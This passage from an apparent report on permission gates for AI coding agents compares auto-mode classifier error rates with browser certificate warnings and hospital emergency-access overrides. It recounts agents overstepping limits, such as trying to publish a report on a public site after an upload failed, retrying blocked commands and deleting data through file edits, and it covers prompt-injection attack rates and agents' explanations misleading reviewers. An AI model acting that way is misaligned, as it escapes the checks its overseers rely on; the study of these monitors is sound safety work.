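Agents also look for other methods after ordinary failures, and these methods can be worse than the original action. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

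### Error rates on ambiguous tasks

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found that it blocked 22 of 111 safe actions (19.8%). That is about 50 times the rate Anthropic reported, but the tasks were very different.

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests about deleting stored files and old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, and restarting services. The requests made the user's aim clear but often didn't specify the exact targets. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster that also held jobs with similar names, some belonging to other people. The correct targets followed from the ticket number, the owner, and whether the request concerned a test system or a live one.

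The false-positive rate was higher because the safe actions were hard to tell from the unsafe ones. Most ordinary coding calls, such as running a project's tests, are much easier to judge. More than half of the 253 actions the agent attempted were unsafe, but this doesn't explain the higher rate, which counts only safe actions.

A small share of difficult calls could produce both figures. Suppose the classifier falsely blocked 19.8% of ambiguous calls and none of the others. If 2% of calls were ambiguous, the overall rate would be:

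```
0.02 × 19.8% + 0.98 × 0% ≈ 0.4%
```

The 2% is assumed, but the calculation shows why a company shouldn't expect 0.4% from an agent that mostly does ambiguous work. Even within the test, the rate varied from 9.2% on low-risk systems to 34.8% on high-risk ones. Service restarts accounted for 13 of the 22 false blocks. The agent often retried blocked commands one at a time, and each retry counted as another false block.

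The rates also depend on which actions each study counted. Ji and colleagues left out calls that only read data, which Claude Code allows automatically. If Anthropic's 10,000 calls included some of these, they would have lowered its rate. The 111 safe actions in the independent test also included 42 file edits that the classifier never judged. It blocked 31.9% of the other 69.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. In an example from Anthropic, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the closest name and tries to delete it. Anthropic wants auto mode to block this, because the user may have meant another job. Ji and colleagues count a block in a similar case as false if the agent happened to pick the right job. The classifier can't see the list of jobs the agent retrieved, so it can't confirm the choice.

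The rate of missed violations also differed. In the independent test, auto mode failed to block 81.0% of all unsafe actions and 70.3% of those that reached the classifier. The unsafe actions that didn't reach the classifier were edits inside the project folder, which a fixed rule allows. That rule suits source code, but some project files in this test represented live resources, so changing a file amounted to deleting stored data. Agents often made such edits because the usual command wasn't available in the simulated system, which may be less common in practice.

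| Actions | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' tool calls | 0.4% | Not measured |
| Real actions beyond the user's authorization | Not measured | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, all changes | 19.8% | 81.0% |
| Ambiguous tasks, changes the classifier judged | 31.9% | 70.3% |

The independent test used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the version of auto mode available in April 2026. Another model judged which actions were safe, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. On a set of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, these and other changes reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Anthropic didn't report a new false-positive rate alongside that result.

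### What companies report from daily use

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), written for Anthropic, collects accounts from three companies. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included a denial. Auto mode therefore falsely blocked something in at most about 10% of these sessions, and presumably in fewer, since some denials were likely correct. That is below the 18% calculated above for tasks of 50 calls, but the sessions may have been shorter, or the false blocks may have been concentrated in a few of them.

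The companies also added fixed limits where they didn't want the classifier to decide. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and its contents. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages because he doesn't want Claude to contact people for him. With that setting, both versions of the email to Dana would need a person's approval. An engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode and checks each call himself when he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic published these customer stories to promote the product, so they illustrate how people use auto mode but can't establish how often it is wrong.

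Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The result favours auto mode, but users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions manually may do riskier work. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share of flagged sessions would also be lower there, even if auto mode prevented no harm.

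All these records come from a gate that leaves the difficult decisions to a model, so they don't give a false-block rate for a guardrail made only of fixed sequence rules, such as the company's rule about raw invoice rows. The company could estimate its own rate by logging the calls the rule would block before enforcing it, and having staff check a sample of them.

### Warnings about website certificates

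Web browsers have much longer records of people overriding a block. When a browser opens a secure connection, it checks the site's certificate, a digital document that proves the site's identity. The check may fail because someone is intercepting the connection or because the site's owner let the certificate expire. The browser usually can't tell which, so it blocks the page but, in most cases, lets the user continue.

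Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data from Chrome and Firefox to study how users responded to 25.4 million security warnings in May and June 2013. Users continued past 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 33.0% of Firefox's. They continued past only 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and phishing (sites that imitate others to steal passwords), depending on the browser and the type of warning.

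The malware and phishing warnings came from a list of known dangerous sites and were almost always right, whereas many certificate warnings were false alarms. People overrode the malware and phishing warnings less often, which fits the idea that they take a warning more seriously when it is usually correct. This is a reason to reduce a guardrail's false blocks even when people can easily override them.

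But Chrome's override rate for certificate warnings was twice Firefox's, which accuracy can't explain. The browsers also handled exceptions differently. Firefox required three clicks and, by default, remembered the exception permanently, while Chrome required one click and showed the warning again on later visits. Someone who used a misconfigured site every day could therefore add many overrides to Chrome's total but only one to Firefox's.

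Akhawe and Felt note that a user who continues past a warning may have ignored it or may have correctly decided that it was a false alarm. About a fifth of the Firefox users who continued unticked the option to store the exception permanently, so they had read at least part of the dialog.

### How long a browser should remember an exception

*A Week to Remember* (Weinberger and Felt, 2016) tested whether Chrome should store exceptions for longer. Storing them longer spares people repeated false alarms, which they learn to ignore, but it also leaves anyone who accepted a real attack by mistake exposed for longer.

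They randomly assigned Chrome users to one of six storage periods. After a three-month warm-up, which gave even the longest exceptions time to expire, they recorded about 1.6 million warnings over 28 days. They measured how often users heeded a warning. They also measured what they called the regret rate, the share of cases in which someone who had overridden a warning heeded the same warning after the exception expired.

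| Chrome remembers the exception for | Warnings heeded | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser restarts | 56.4% | 16.0% |
| One day | 63.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 66.8% | 17.4% |
| One week | 69.9% | 20.6% |
| One month | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Three months | 75.3% | 25.9% |

Weinberger and Felt decided to accept up to five percentage points more regret than under the original policy, which kept exceptions until the browser restarted. Keeping exceptions for one week had the highest share of heeded warnings within that limit, so Google adopted it in Chrome 45 in September 2015. Across 9.3 million warnings after the launch, users heeded 71.8%, and the regret rate was 18.2%. Weinberger and Felt say a company that tolerated more regret could reasonably have picked three months.

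The higher share of heeded warnings doesn't prove that people paid more attention. Suppose Ana visits the same misconfigured site every day for a week and always continues, and also heeds three warnings on other sites. If the browser warns her every day, she heeds three of ten warnings, or 30%. If it remembers her first exception for the week, she makes the same choices but heeds three of four, or 75%. Remembering the exception still spares her six useless warnings. Weinberger and Felt cite a brain-imaging study in which people processed a security message less after seeing it just once, so those six warnings could have made her less attentive to a real one.

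The regret rate is also an indirect measure of mistaken decisions. Someone may heed a warning the second time because the site no longer seems worth the trouble, not because the first decision was a mistake.

In a survey several months after the change, 49% of Australian and 60% of American respondents said they didn't know how long Chrome would remember an exception. Just over half in each country said they would prefer it to last for a single use. Designers of agent permissions probably can't count on users to keep track of when exceptions expire.

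Two other parts of the design limit the damage from a long exception. Chrome ties each exception to a hash of the certificate, so a new certificate with an error triggers a new warning. It also deletes the exception as soon as the site presents a valid certificate. If someone accepts an attacker's certificate on a public network and later visits the same site from a safe network, the exception ends then, even if the week isn't over.

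An agent system could use the same approach. If Ben allows an email because the release ticket is missing from the log, any unused part of that permission should lapse once the ticket appears. The one-week period is harder to transfer because the attachments to an agent's emails change from day to day, while a site's certificate usually stays the same.

### Emergency access to hospital records

In hospitals, a false block can endanger a patient. A doctor treating an unconscious patient from another ward may need a record that the usual access rules block. Many hospital systems therefore let staff override the rules in an emergency. The system typically asks for a reason, opens the record at once and logs the access for later review. This is often called "breaking the glass", after the glass over a fire alarm.

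Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on exceptions of this kind. They found that staff used these overrides, which were meant for unusual cases, so often and so widely that they had become part of ordinary work.

Routine use undermines later review, the main safeguard once the record is open. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a report from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, simulated two scenarios in a fictional hospital. It concluded that a large hospital couldn't review every logged extension of access, and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job.

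For example, suppose staff override the rule 2,000 times a day and each case takes two minutes to check. A full review would take about 67 hours every day. A reviewer with two hours could check 60 cases, or 3%. If the reviewer picked them at random, an improper access would have at most a 3% chance of being found. Most of the 60 would also be legitimate, so the reviewer would have to spot rare harmful cases among them, as someone answering permission prompts does.

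Focusing review on suspicious cases would help, but reducing the number of exceptions would help more. According to the Norwegian report, a different method of access control would probably make review easier and save staff considerable time, because they would no longer have to keep unblocking information they need for everyday work. A company can likewise treat frequent exceptions to a rule as a sign that the rule is blocking normal work.

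Granting access first and reviewing it later suits hospitals because waiting can do more harm than someone improperly viewing a record. Ana's email, however, can usually wait an hour, and once Dana has the raw rows, the disclosure can't be undone. The method suits agent actions that are urgent or easy to undo, such as restarting a failed test server.

Later review also works partly by deterring misuse. A doctor who opens a neighbour's record out of curiosity knows that the log will show the doctor's name and that the hospital can discipline them. If hidden instructions in a vendor's note cause an agent to request the exception, the log will name the agent and perhaps Ana, while the attacker, who is outside the company, has little to fear.

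### Faster requests and manipulated explanations

A person can open only so many web pages or patient records in an hour, which limits the number of exceptions. Agents can make requests much faster, and one person can run several agents at once. An engineer at Nuro told Vorwerck that he usually has three or four sessions open, and that one agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Suppose four agents each make 200 calls an hour. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, they would run into about three false blocks an hour. At the 8.5% rate of the classifier's first stage, they would run into 68, more than one a minute.

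Auto mode stops a session after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. These limits apply to each session separately, so four sessions could reach 80 blocks before the total limit stopped them all. A company that lets people override blocks also needs a limit per person or per day. Otherwise, adding agents gives the same person more requests to answer.

Agents also differ in who explains the request. A browser writes its own certificate warning, so an attacker who intercepts the connection can't reword it. A doctor who overrides an access rule gives the reason personally and can answer questions about it later. An agent's explanation is less reliable because the agent may have copied it from a hostile document or may be wrong.

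Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, withholding the agent's explanations and the tool results. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on actions that exceeded the user's authorization. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, the classifier missed fewer harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

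Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well agents resist hidden instructions. None of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks bypassed, so auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent. The effect of a reviewer is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's model reviewer. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, so the figures aren't a reliable ranking of the two products.

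If the log holds only reasons written by agents, the agents could manipulate the people who review exceptions afterwards, just as they could manipulate the people who approve them. Like an approval prompt, the log should show facts that the monitor has checked.
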